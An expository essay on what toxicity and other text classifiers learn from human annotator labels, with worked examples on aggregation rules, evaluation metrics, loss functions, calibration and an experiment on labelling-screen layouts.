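# What text classifiers learn from human labels

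## What it means to train a classifier on human labels

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam and not spam, or toxic and not toxic. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they collect example texts, ask people to label each one with a category, and fit a statistical model to the results. The model can then assign a category or a score to texts that nobody has labelled. News sites have used classifiers to moderate reader comments, and social scientists use them to extend the labels from a small hand-labelled sample to a collection too large to read.

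A toxicity classifier is trained on texts and the labels that particular people gave them after reading particular instructions. The training data contains no direct measurements of toxicity, so a high score does not by itself show that a post is toxic, though people tend to read it that way. Whether the score should be called a measure of toxicity depends on how the labels relate to toxicity and on what the model learned from them.

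### From a post to a score

Suppose someone writes on a town's online forum, "Oh good, another genius with a plan to fix the buses." A company building a toxicity classifier collects the post along with thousands of others. It shows the post, without the surrounding conversation, to five annotators, the people who assign the labels, and asks each of them to answer yes or no to whether it is toxic. Above the buttons is a definition the company borrowed from Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the public page of a Google service that scores comments for publishers. It defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

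A company asks five annotators whether a post about buses is toxic. Three answer yes and two answer no. Of the three, one reads the post as mocking a particular person, another dislikes sarcasm in general, and the third thought the post was harmless but hit the wrong button. The two who answer no take it for ordinary grumbling. The company keeps only the majority answer, so its database records "toxic" and not the five separate answers.

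The software then trains the model by comparing the model's scores with the stored labels and adjusting its internal settings to reduce the mismatches. It repeats this many thousands of times. The trained model is a function that maps text to a number between 0 and 1. It gives the new post "Brilliant work from our parking experts, as always" a score of 0.71. The company has set its threshold at 0.5, so the post goes to a moderator.

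Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected labels in much this way for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", with five people rating each comment. They chose five after a pilot in which ten people rated each comment. In the pilot, the running average was within 10% of the ten-person average for 37% of the comments after two ratings, and for 78% after five. Raters in the main study disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. *Venire* (2024), a study of a moderation tool, reduced the same ratings to yes or no and found that 30% of its test comments split three to two, so the bus post is an ordinary case.

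### Four things called "toxic"

So far, the word "toxic" has referred to four things. The *construct* is the property the company wants to detect, as distinct from any record of it. An annotator's *judgement* is what that one reader takes the post to be. The *label* is the category stored in the database, which may come from one annotator or from several combined. The *learned function* is the mapping from text to output that the trained model carries out. Any two of these can differ. The annotator who hit the wrong button judged the post harmless but recorded a "yes", and the majority rule then combined that yes with two others into the single label "toxic". The model's output of 0.71 was for a post that no annotator has read.

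Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put part of this into the notation of measurement theory. They write annotator *i*'s judgement of text *j* as μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is the reading that annotators share and δ_ij is the annotator's own stable departure from it. The recorded answer also depends on disturbances such as ambiguity in the text, the annotator's general strictness or laxity, and momentary inattention. In the bus example, δ covers reading the post as a sneer rather than as grumbling, while pressing the wrong button is inattention. Where δ is negligible, each text has one true label and disagreement is error. Chew and colleagues say that in some tasks, including toxicity, disagreement may instead come from several coherent readings. They want researchers to check which case applies to a dataset before treating its consensus as the truth.

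When annotators disagree, the label also depends on the rule for combining their answers. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives an example from GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged with 28 emotion categories. For the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" five annotators gave five different answers. The dataset's rule kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, which left only "approval", although three of the five had not chosen it. Rules also differ between datasets. In Civil Comments, a large archive of comments on news articles, Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic. Most of the comments have four raters, so a two-two tie counts as toxic, whereas a strict majority rule would count it as non-toxic.

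Toxicity may not exist apart from people's judgements. Some categories do, such as whether a program or a person runs an account, so an annotator who guesses "bot" can be wrong. *How we do things with words* (Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues, 2019) argues that social and cultural concepts such as hate speech have no absolute ground truth, because several definitions may be valid and people contest them over time. The borrowed definition of toxicity falls between these cases, because "rude" calls for a judgement, while "likely to make someone leave" predicts behaviour that one could in principle check. A company could also define toxicity as whatever most members of the forum would find toxic. Toxicity would then be a fact about the members' judgements, and the open question would be how well the five annotators represent the members.

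### Three things the model may have learned

One possible answer is that the model has learned the construct, toxicity. On this view, the labels are imperfect evidence of toxicity, just as readings from an imprecise thermometer are imperfect evidence of temperature. If the annotators' mistakes are random and unrelated to the content of the text, they tend to cancel out over many labels, and the model learns toxicity.

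The model may instead have learned how these annotators label. If they mark swearing as toxic even between friends, they are making a systematic error. The error recurs for a recognisable kind of text, so more labels of the same sort will not cancel it, and a model can learn it. Kucharski takes roughly this view of the model that the GoEmotions team trained, and he includes the team's rule for combining labels in what it learned. He writes that such a model is at best "learning the aggregation rule".

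At worst, the model may have learned only a rule that happens to fit the labels on the sampled texts. If people on the bus forum write "genius" only when they are being sarcastic, a model could do well by flagging "genius". Nguyen and colleagues mention a real case in which the name of an Australian television show was one of the strongest cues for the label "sexism" in expert-labelled tweets, because people liked to post sexist comments about its contestants.

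These answers lead to different predictions. Researchers can test them by changing one part of the labelling and measuring how well a finished model, without retraining, agrees with the new labels.

| What the model learned | Other annotators, same kind of post | New instructions, same kind of post | Same annotators, new kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity itself | Agreement holds, if the newcomers recognise toxicity as well as the old annotators did | Agreement holds, unless the new wording describes a different property | Agreement holds, if the annotators still recognise toxicity there |
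| How these annotators label | Agreement falls on the posts where the two groups differ | Agreement falls on the posts that the new wording moves | Agreement holds, mistakes included |
| A rule that fits the sampled posts | Agreement falls on the posts where the two groups differ | Agreement falls on the posts that the new wording moves | Agreement falls wherever the cue and the label part company |

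Testing a classifier against labels from different annotators can show whether it learned to detect toxicity or to reproduce the original annotators' habits. We need new texts to find out whether it learned those habits or just a cue that happened to match their labels. Real models probably learn a mixture, with something close to toxicity for blunt threats and something closer to a cue for sarcasm.

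*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) has some evidence of the kind listed in the table. It reports new labels for three toxic-text datasets and compares the old and new labels with the output of existing classifiers. One version of the classifier Detoxify agreed comparatively well with the original labels of the Jigsaw dataset, which the paper attributes to Detoxify's training on Jigsaw data. This result fits the model having learned its annotators' habits, but it fits the model having learned a cue in the text just as well, since the texts had not changed. The model may also have seen some of the same comments in training.

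### Ground truth and the usual measures

Engineers commonly call the stored labels "ground truth". According to Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, the term has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken at ground level rather than read from an image taken far above. In machine learning it has come to mean whatever dataset the developers treat as holding the true values. Högberg and colleagues argue that every such dataset is one of many that people could have made. In one of their examples, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. When the investigators assigned the same pixels to five coarser types and trained again, the new model reached 92%. Which set of types is right depends on what the map is for.

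To check a model, developers randomly set aside some labelled texts before training and never train on them. These texts are called the held-out test set. Suppose the bus-forum company holds out 100 posts, 20 of them labelled "toxic", and the model flags 24 posts, including 16 of the 20 labelled "toxic".

*Accuracy* is the share of posts on which model and label match. Here they match on 16 toxic posts and 72 others, so accuracy is 88%. This overstates how well the model does, because a program that never flags anything would match on 80 posts and score 80%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the match rates within each category. The model matches on 16 of the 20 toxic posts (80%) and 72 of the 80 others (90%), so its balanced accuracy is 85%, compared with 50% for the program that never flags anything.

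*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that have the label, here 16 of 24, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of labelled posts that the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Flagging all 100 posts would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 20%, so people often report *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two. The model's F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73, compared with 0.33 for flagging every post.

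Researchers also need to measure how well annotators agree, allowing for agreement by chance. If nearly every post is harmless, two people who answer "no" without reading will almost always agree. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this. To calculate it, researchers divide the disagreement they observe, D_o, by the disagreement that chance alone would produce, D_e, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose four posts have five annotators each and receive 3, 5, 1 and 0 yes answers. Each post has ten pairs of annotators. Six pairs disagree on the first post, four on the third and none on the others, so D_o is 10/40, or 0.25. The 20 answers together include 9 yeses and 11 noes. If two are drawn at random, 99 of the 190 possible pairs contain one yes and one no, so D_e is 99/190, or 0.52. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.52, or 0.52, even though 75% of the pairs agreed. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives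 the general formula, which also covers texts with unequal numbers of annotators.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) repeats a rule of thumb that data need an alpha of at least 0.667 to support conclusions, while Nguyen and colleagues report that communication scholars usually require 0.80. Toxicity labels tend to fall below both thresholds. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports 0.56 for toxicity after three rounds of annotator training, and lists 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64 for earlier datasets. We can't tell from a low alpha alone whether the annotators were careless or read the posts differently. Even a high alpha would be only weak evidence that the labels capture the intended construct, because annotators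 can all make the same mistake.

### What a test score measures

The measures above compare the model's output with labels. Textbook definitions of precision and recall often refer to "toxic texts", and *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020), for instance, defines recall by the number of toxic texts in the dataset. This is harmless shorthand for texts labelled "toxic", which are all anyone can count. The labels in a held-out test set come from the same labelling process as the training labels, with the same way of choosing texts, the same question and screen, the same pool of annotators, and the same rule for combining answers. Test accuracy is therefore the model's rate of agreement with that process on more texts of the same sort.

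Suppose the annotators who mark friendly swearing as toxic label a test set of 100 posts. They label 20 posts "toxic", of which 15 are abusive and 5 are friends swearing at each other. All 20 contain a swear word, and none of the other 80 does. A model that had learned to detect toxicity would label the 5 friendly posts "not toxic" and score 95%. A model that had learned the annotators' habits would score 100%, and so would a list of swear words. A company choosing by test accuracy would reject the only one of the three that detects toxicity, and would have no basis for choosing between the other two. If the annotators did not have this habit and had labeled the 5 friendly posts "not toxic", the first two models would both have scored 100%.

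The same predictions can score differently depending on which labels they are compared with. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked at a toxicity task on which models reportedly reach a ROC AUC of 0.95. (ROC AUC is the chance that the model scores a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one; guessing gives 0.5.) They estimated that even a classifier that reproduced every combined label perfectly would reach only 0.73 when compared with the individual annotators' own opinions, after allowing for slips and inconsistencies.

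The problem of lucky cues is well documented outside toxicity classification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models repeatedly on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. The models scored alike on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which are sets of inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. Held-out performance therefore had not determined which rule each model used. The effect appeared in image, medical and language tasks. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that scores on familiar data cannot be used to identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without further assumptions. *On Aligning Prediction Models with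 Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem in predicting clinical risk.

A model can agree better with human labels and still give a worse answer about a trend in the data. Yue compared two language models, Claude Haiku and Gemma, on about 60,000 news comments, with each model flagging as many comments as the crowd did. Both models followed written instructions instead of training on these labels, but agreement means the same thing in either case. Haiku agreed with the crowd better, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for chance) of 0.31 against Gemma's 0.26. But toxicity falls slightly as a reply thread gets deeper when measured by the crowd's labels. It also falls by Gemma's labels, but rises by Haiku's.

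Test accuracy is still useful. D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source, and a forum that only wants to reproduce its own moderators' decisions on its own posts may need little more. The score is harder to apply to other people's judgments or other texts, and the evidence is often hard to interpret because both change together. Kumar and colleagues found that only half of their participants agreed when Perspective rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, but their raters and many of their comments came from outside the service's training data. The *Benchmark Study* found that five toxicity detectors agreed moderately with human raters on programmers' chat messages and poorly on their code reviews, with F-scores well below those on a sample of Jigsaw comments. New raters had labelled these new texts too. To find out whether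 the detectors did worse because they had learned the Jigsaw annotators' habits or because a cue they relied on stopped working, someone would have to ask the Jigsaw annotators to label the code reviews.

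## What the training objective makes a model approximate

The *loss function* measures the mismatch between a model's output and a stored label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The loss function and the source of the labels together determine which outputs would make that average as low as possible. The model approximates these outputs.

### The supervisor

The usual description comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new ones. Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, divides learning from examples into three parts. A generator draws inputs x independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. A supervisor returns an output y for each input, according to a conditional distribution P(y|x) that is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine can implement any function in a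 given set. Vapnik's *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999) describes the problem as choosing the function that "predicts the supervisor's response in the best possible way".

On the bus forum, the generator is whatever brings posts into the company's collection. The supervisor is the labelling process, not a teacher who knows the answers. Vapnik's model has no fourth part that holds the true category of each post. He calls any disagreement between the learner and the supervisor a classification error, and it counts as the learner's error even if everyone else would agree with the learner. The supervisor also has to stay fixed. If a company rewords its definition halfway through labelling, it has used two supervisors, and its training set mixes their labels.

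Textbooks often begin with a simpler case, in which each input has one correct label. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a visitor to an island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. They assume at first that there is a "correct" labelling function f, so that a papaya with features x always has the label y = f(x). *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a textbook chapter on neural networks, says that a feedforward network is meant to approximate some function that maps an input to a category. Vapnik mentions this case in a footnote, as a special case in which the supervisor always gives the same answer to the same input.

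Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the labelling function f "correct". The word is harmless in their papaya example, where the visitor tastes the fruit and the label records the taste. For toxicity, it suggests more than the theory needs. They define successful learning as a guarantee that holds for every labelling function, including one that marks all swearing as toxic, so their theorems can't depend on f being right about anything outside the labels.

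### Imitating the supervisor and identifying its rule

In the 2006 afterword to an older book, *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, Vapnik replaces the supervisor with a black box that takes an input and returns one of two answers. A learner can approximate the box well by finding a function close to the one it uses, or by finding any function that predicts its answers about as well. To illustrate the difference, he draws two groups of points with a straight line and a wavy curve between them, which are very different functions but sort the points in nearly the same way.

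Vapnik's lecture slides distinguish two goals, identification and imitation. *Problems of Empirical Inference Science* defines identification as finding a function f close to the best available function f₀, so that ‖f − f₀‖ ≤ ε. Imitation requires only that their risks be close, so that R(f) − R(f₀) ≤ ε, where the risk R is the expected loss over everything the generator and supervisor might produce.

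Vapnik argues that it is sometimes useful to imitate a hidden rule's answers and give up the more ambitious goal of recovering the rule itself. His case comes from the Perceptron, an early learning program that recognised ten handwritten digits, in a space of 400 dimensions, after training on 512 examples. The classical method would first have estimated how each kind of digit was distributed. Even a simple version of that needs about n²/2 parameters in n dimensions, or 80,000 here, and several examples for each parameter. Recovering a rule from its answers can also turn a small error in the data into a large error in the rule.

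Neither of Vapnik's goals, identifying the annotators' rule or imitating it, requires that rule to capture the construct the labels are meant to measure. If annotators mark every swear word as toxic, a model could meet either goal and still be a poor toxicity detector.

### What each loss function rewards

Suppose the company stores each annotator's answer to the bus post separately, and that 60% of the answers would be "toxic" if it kept asking people from the same pool. Let p be this proportion and q be the model's score for the post.

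The most common loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, also called log loss. It charges −log q when the label is "toxic" and −log(1 − q) when it is not, so a confident score on the wrong side is very expensive. Averaged over the answers to this one post, the charge is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Adding and subtracting the same terms splits this into two parts:

[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

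The first bracket is the *entropy* of the answers, which depends on how divided the annotators are, not on the model. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the model's score from the annotators' proportion. Its slope with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when the score is below p and positive when it is above. The divergence therefore has its only minimum at q = p, where it equals zero, so the best score for the bus post is the annotators' proportion, 0.6.

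The same split works for any number of categories, and the web tutorial *Cross entropy and KL divergence* gives the general form. *Information Theory for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU in Munich, adds that minimising the divergence is the same as maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable.

Squared loss is (y − q)², with y equal to 1 for "toxic" and 0 otherwise. Its average is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Again, one term, p(1 − p), depends only on the annotators, and the other is zero when the score equals p. Vapnik derives the general version, in which the target is the mean of the supervisor's answers. For yes-or-no labels, the mean is the proportion of yeses. On a rating scale, the mean does not show how much annotators disagree. A post that half the annotators rate 0 and half rate 4 has the same mean as a post that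 everyone rates 2. Cross-entropy over the five ratings would distinguish the two posts, because its target is the probability of each rating.

Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong category and 0 for a right one. For the bus post, the average loss is 0.4 if the classifier answers "toxic" and 0.6 if it answers "harmless". The most probable label gives the lowest average loss, so the best answer would be "toxic" whether 51% or 99% of the human labels were "toxic". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the rule that always gives the most probable label the *Bayes optimal predictor*, and no classifier has a lower error rate against the same labels.

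The table gives the average loss on the bus post for four possible scores. Logarithms are natural, and the zero-one column uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Model's score | Cross-entropy | Squared loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.865 | 0.330 | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0.4 |
| 0.71 | 0.701 | 0.252 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.330 | 0.4 |

Even a model whose score matches the annotators' split exactly has a cross-entropy of 0.673, which is the entropy of their labels. A developer who saw that figure without knowing how the annotators had split might think the model was badly trained.

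The zero-one column also shows why developers seldom train neural networks on that loss directly. Moving the score from 0.90 to 0.71 leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't indicate which way to adjust the model. Developers usually train with cross-entropy and apply a threshold afterwards. If the scores are right, a threshold of 0.5 then selects the most probable label.

Vapnik's two goals are more similar under cross-entropy and squared loss, because the amount by which either loss exceeds its minimum measures the model's distance from P(y|x), averaged over the texts that the generator produces. A model with nearly the lowest possible loss must therefore give nearly the right probabilities on most of those texts, though it may arrive at them differently from the annotators. Errors on rare texts barely change the average. If one post in 10,000 is of some unusual kind and the model's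 score for it is off by 0.5, that error adds only 0.000025 to the squared loss.

The company can also train on proportions, giving the software "0.6 toxic" in place of five separate answers. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes earlier work that uses such label distributions as "soft" training targets, because reducing repeated judgements to one label can discard useful information. Under cross-entropy, three yeses and two noes give the same average loss as a single target of 0.6, so both methods train the software toward the same score. Storing only the majority vote changes the target, because the software is then trained to predict the result of the vote instead of the proportion of yeses.

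### When the same text gets different answers

The common description of a classifier as learning a function from text to label is accurate only if the labelling process would always give the same text the same label, because a function has exactly one output for each input. The process nearly does this for a blunt threat, but it would not always give the bus post the same label.

The model can still approximate a function that maps each text to a label distribution. For the bus post, the function's value is 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make this change in their third chapter, replacing the correct labelling function with a probability for each label. They do this because two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different. The taste also depends on things the visitor has not measured, so it seems partly random.

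With toxicity labels, one thing missing from the model's input is usually who did the labelling. Let w_a be the share of labels that come from annotator a, and suppose the company assigns posts to annotators at random. Then

P(y|x) = Σ_a w_a P(y|x, a).

The label distribution is an average of the individual annotators' distributions, weighted by how many labels each annotator contributes. The same formula applies to groups of annotators.

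Suppose annotators in group A call a post toxic 30% of the time, and annotators in group B call it toxic 90% of the time. If group A supplies 80% of the labels, the target is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. If each group supplies half, it is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60. With the threshold at 0.5, the first model leaves the post up and the second sends it to a moderator, even though each group judges the post the same way in both cases. The post goes to a moderator only if group B supplies more than a third of the labels.

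Each group is weighted by its share of the labels, regardless of its size. If the two groups are the same size but each member of A labels four times as many posts, A's weight is 80%. A company can therefore change its model's decisions unintentionally, for example by paying per post and letting the fastest workers do most of the labelling.

Each model's prediction is correct by the standard of its own training data. If each company tested its model on labels from its own pool, the "not toxic" prediction would match 58% of the labels for this post, and the "toxic" prediction would match 60%. If the companies swapped test sets, the figures would fall to 40% and 42%.

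A score of 0.42 is also too high for group A and too low for group B. One remedy is to tell the model whose answer to predict. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) gives language models a question and an annotator's ID and has them produce that annotator's decision and explanation. The target is then P(y|x, a), which in the example would be 0.3 for a typical member of A and 0.9 for a typical member of B. The ID is useful only if the model can connect it to other information about the annotator. The study's simplest setting supplies the ID without any of the annotator's past answers, so it measures only the model's default behavior. Other settings add examples of those answers or a written profile of the annotator's habits.

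The same averaging applies to context the model can't see. Suppose the annotators see the whole thread but the model receives only "Nice one, genius". On this forum, 70% of the posts with those words pass between friends, and annotators mark 10% of them toxic. The other 30% are replies to strangers, and annotators mark 80% of those toxic. The best score for the words alone is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, and the model has to give that score to both kinds of post. If replies to strangers rose to 60% of such posts, the best score would become 0.52, even though the annotators would judge each exchange as before.

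The bus company, by contrast, hides the conversation from its annotators as well as from the model. The annotators have to guess who is speaking to whom, and P(y|x) reflects their guesses. A model trained on their labels approximates how people read the post without its context, which may differ from how they would read it on average if they saw the context.

### Why a real model misses the target

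So far we have assumed that the model can give any score to any text, but real models can compute only some functions. Vapnik notes that when the target function is not one of these, minimising squared loss leads to the one that is closest to it on average over the inputs the generator produces.

Suppose a model registers only whether a post contains "genius". Three quarters of the posts with that word are sarcastic, and annotators mark those toxic 60% of the time. The rest are sincere, and annotators mark those toxic 4% of the time. The model's best prediction for every post with the word is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.46, because it can't use the other words that would distinguish the sarcastic posts from the sincere ones.

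A *proper* loss, such as cross-entropy or squared loss, has its lowest expected value when the model predicts the true probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out that training usually searches restricted families of functions that are unlikely to contain those probabilities. They therefore prove a weaker guarantee: if no gentle readjustment of a model's finished scores would reduce the loss by much, the model is close to *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the texts scoring near 0.7 carry the label. They think well-trained deep networks plausibly meet this condition.

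Calibration is a much weaker condition than matching P(y|x). The crude model is perfectly calibrated on posts containing "genius", because it scores them 0.46 and 46% of them carry the label, but that score is wrong for both the sarcastic posts and the sincere ones. Calibration is also measured against labels, so a calibrated score of 0.7 means that the labelling process marks about seven in ten such posts as toxic.

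Limited data is another obstacle. Companies don't know P(y|x), so they use software that minimises the average loss on the labelled sample and hope that the true average falls too. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show how this can fail with a rule that memorises the label of every papaya in the sample and calls all others not tasty. The rule makes no errors on the sample, but it is wrong about half of new papayas, because half of all papayas in their example are tasty.

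Restricting the set of rules in advance protects against this. If the set contains |H| rules and one of them matches the labelling function perfectly, then log(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rules, an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, this is 337 examples. No rule can match perfectly when annotators disagree about the same text. In that case, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David require only that a learner's error be close to that of the best rule in the set. They also say that no algorithm can be guaranteed to match the Bayes optimal predictor without some prior assumption about the data.

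A text classifier's shortage of labels is most severe for individual posts. If 60% of a pool of annotators would call a post "toxic", exactly three out of five annotators drawn from that pool will do so only 35% of the time, and many datasets have fewer than five labels per text. The model can estimate a probability near 0.6 for the bus post only by pooling its labels with those of posts it treats as similar. Which posts it treats as similar depends partly on how the developers built and trained it.

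Training may also fail to find the settings with the lowest loss. Neural networks learn by adjusting their settings in the direction that reduces the loss, and Vapnik warns that such methods guarantee only a local minimum, a point where any small change raises the loss. Developers may stop training before it reaches one. Vapnik treats early stopping as a form of regularisation, a deliberate limit on how closely a model fits its sample, so it can sometimes give better results on new texts than training to a minimum.

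Most text classifiers today also start from a language model trained to predict words in a huge collection of text. The loss formula has no term for this. The starting point would make no difference to scores on texts like the sampled ones if labels were unlimited and the search were perfect, but it can matter a lot with a few thousand labels, because the language model already treats some phrases as similar before it receives any labels. The classifier may correctly label an insult that no annotator saw because the insult resembles ones they did see. These similarities come from the earlier training text and may not match the company's definition of toxicity.

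### What the labels leave undecided

The labels determine what the model is trained to approximate. With ideal cross-entropy training, the model learns P(y|x), the probability that the company's labelling process gives text x the label y. This holds whatever that process responds to, because the formulas contain no separate term for toxicity.

Training on human labels cannot distinguish correct labels from systematic annotator errors. Suppose two friends swear at each other in a post, and 80% of annotators mark it toxic. If the company wants to find posts that most people object to, and the annotators correctly reported that they object to this one, the model is right about the post. If the company wants to find posts that drive people out of a discussion, but nobody would leave over this one and the annotators were reacting to the swear words, the model repeats a systematic error. The labels,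 the loss, each training step and the finished model are identical in both cases. Changing the loss function would not help, since every loss function compares the model's output only with the labels.

Inferring the construct from labels requires an added assumption. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) gives one for learning about a true label from two human coders who sometimes make mistakes. It assumes that the coders err independently and that the text affects their labels only through the true label. The second condition allows random error but rules out systematic error. If the random errors are also rare enough, the most probable label is the true one, and a model can be more accurate than its annotators.

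According to the paper, the assumption is reasonable when coding rules are clear enough to determine the label of almost every text, so that most errors come from inattention. It could hold when coders judge whether a post mentions a bus route, but it is hard to defend when they judge rudeness, because they may react to the swearing itself.

There may also be no single true label to recover. Chew and colleagues examined this with VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one statement follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the annotators reviewed the pooled answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the log-odds of an error had a standard deviation of 0.74 between texts and 0.30 between annotators. When they counted an answer as an error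 only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviations were 0.05 between texts and 1.19 between annotators. Four annotators are too few to estimate the last figure precisely, but the reversal is large. A model trained on the pooled labels would have the same target under either definition of error.

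## How the question and the labelling screen change the labels

If the bus company rewords its question or rearranges its screen, and annotators answer differently as a result, its model will learn to predict different labels. Survey researchers have known for decades that such small changes can affect answers. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Answers about opinions shift more easily than answers about facts, so labels such as "toxic" and "hateful" may be especially sensitive to these changes. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a labelling screen changes the labels, and whether that affects a model trained on them.

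### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues drew 3,000 English-language tweets from a corpus of 25,000 that an earlier team had labelled for hate speech and offensive language. They deliberately included tweets on which the earlier annotators had disagreed, and replaced the old labels with new ones. They recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdwork platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts of the labelling screen. Everyone read a tutorial with the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets. Three people per layout labelled each tweet, 15 in all.

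In the simplest layout, annotators saw a tweet above three options (hate speech, offensive language, neither) and could choose both of the first two. Two other layouts had separate questions about hate speech and offensive language on successive screens, with a different order in each layout. In the last two, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again to answer the other.

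| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Two passes through the tweets, hate speech first | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Two passes through the tweets, offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

For the same tweets and the same definition, the highest rate of hate-speech labels was a quarter above the lowest. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators may have picked one option and moved on, or seeing the two categories side by side may have led them to exaggerate the difference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a version with the options in reverse order. They suspect that most projects use the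 single screen, because it needs the fewest clicks.

The size of such effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about it second. In the newer study, with two screens per tweet, this gap was only 1.4 percentage points.

Kern and colleagues also took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared the layouts. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech and between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language. Agreement this low could partly reflect the small panels, which had three annotators each. If 40% of all annotators would call a certain tweet hate speech, a panel of three will produce a majority for "hate speech" 35% of the time, and two separate panels will reach different majorities 46% of the time, even with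 identical screens. The study gives no agreement figure for two panels with the same layout, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the layout.

### Whether the models copied the layout

For each layout, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification, on the labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They kept the individual answers instead of combining them and repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. They tested every model on the other 750 tweets, against the labels from each layout.

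The models' balanced accuracy and ROC AUC were no higher on test labels from their own layout than on test labels from the others. One would expect them to be higher if a model copies its labelling process.

This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because a model doesn't score higher on either measure for matching how often its annotators say yes. Suppose the bus company has 100 posts, of which 20 are blunt insults, 30 are sarcastic remarks and 50 are harmless. Annotators mark 90% of the insults and 5% of the harmless posts toxic under both the old layout and the new one. They mark 45% of the sarcastic remarks toxic under the old layout and 55% under the new one. Two models, one for each layout, learn these percentages perfectly and flag any post they score above 0.5. The old-layout model flags only the insults, while the new-layout model also flags the sarcastic remarks.

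On test labels from the old layout, the old-layout model has higher accuracy than the new-layout model, 82% against 79%. But its balanced accuracy is lower, 75% against 82%, because that measure gives extra weight to finding the rarer category. The two models have the same ROC AUC because they rank the three kinds of post in the same order. Each model has copied its labelling process exactly, but the usual measures either don't show this or give the wrong model a higher score.

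Kern and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with models that copied how readily annotators chose "hate speech" overall. It is evidence against the stronger claim that each layout leads annotators to label different tweets as hateful, in a way that a model can learn from a couple of thousand examples. That would probably have shown up in the ROC AUC.

For hate speech, the predictions of models trained on different layouts agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84, well above the agreement between the layouts' majority labels. A model pools the labels of similar tweets, so many of the chance differences between small panels cancel out. For offensive language, the single screen seems to have affected what the model learned. Models trained on the other four layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the single-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. The single-screen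 labels had also differed most from the others. There is again no comparison between models trained on two sets of labels from the same layout, but the most natural reading is that the models learned mainly what the layouts had in common, plus a little that was specific to each.

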